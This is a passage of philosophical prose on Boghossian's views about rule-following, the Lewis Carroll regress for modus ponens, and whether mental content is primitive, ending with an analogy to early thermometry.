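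*Blind Reasoning* makes a similar argument, following Lewis Carroll. Suppose I had to know that every modus ponens inference is valid before I could use modus ponens. To apply this knowledge to a particular inference, I would have to reason that all such inferences are valid, that this is one of them, and that it is therefore valid. I would already be using modus ponens. Kripke and others have argued that following a rule can't consist in a state without content either, and Boghossian thinks that we can't coherently deny that people follow rules. He concludes that "we both must—and cannot—make sense of" rule-following, and nobody has a comparable argument about charge.

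Boghossian no longer seems satisfied with his 1989 view that only the contents of thoughts are primitive. In *Knowledge of Logic* he holds that it can't be a primitive fact that "if" means what it does, and that other facts must make it so. Limiting the earlier view to thoughts doesn't remove the tension, because the later claim is partly about the words of an inner language of thought.

Still, a theorist who expects content to depend on something else can begin by taking for granted that people have thoughts about horses. People built, compared and improved thermometers long before anyone knew that temperature depends on the motion of molecules. They were entitled to start with hot and cold, but would have been wrong to conclude that there was nothing more to find out about temperature.
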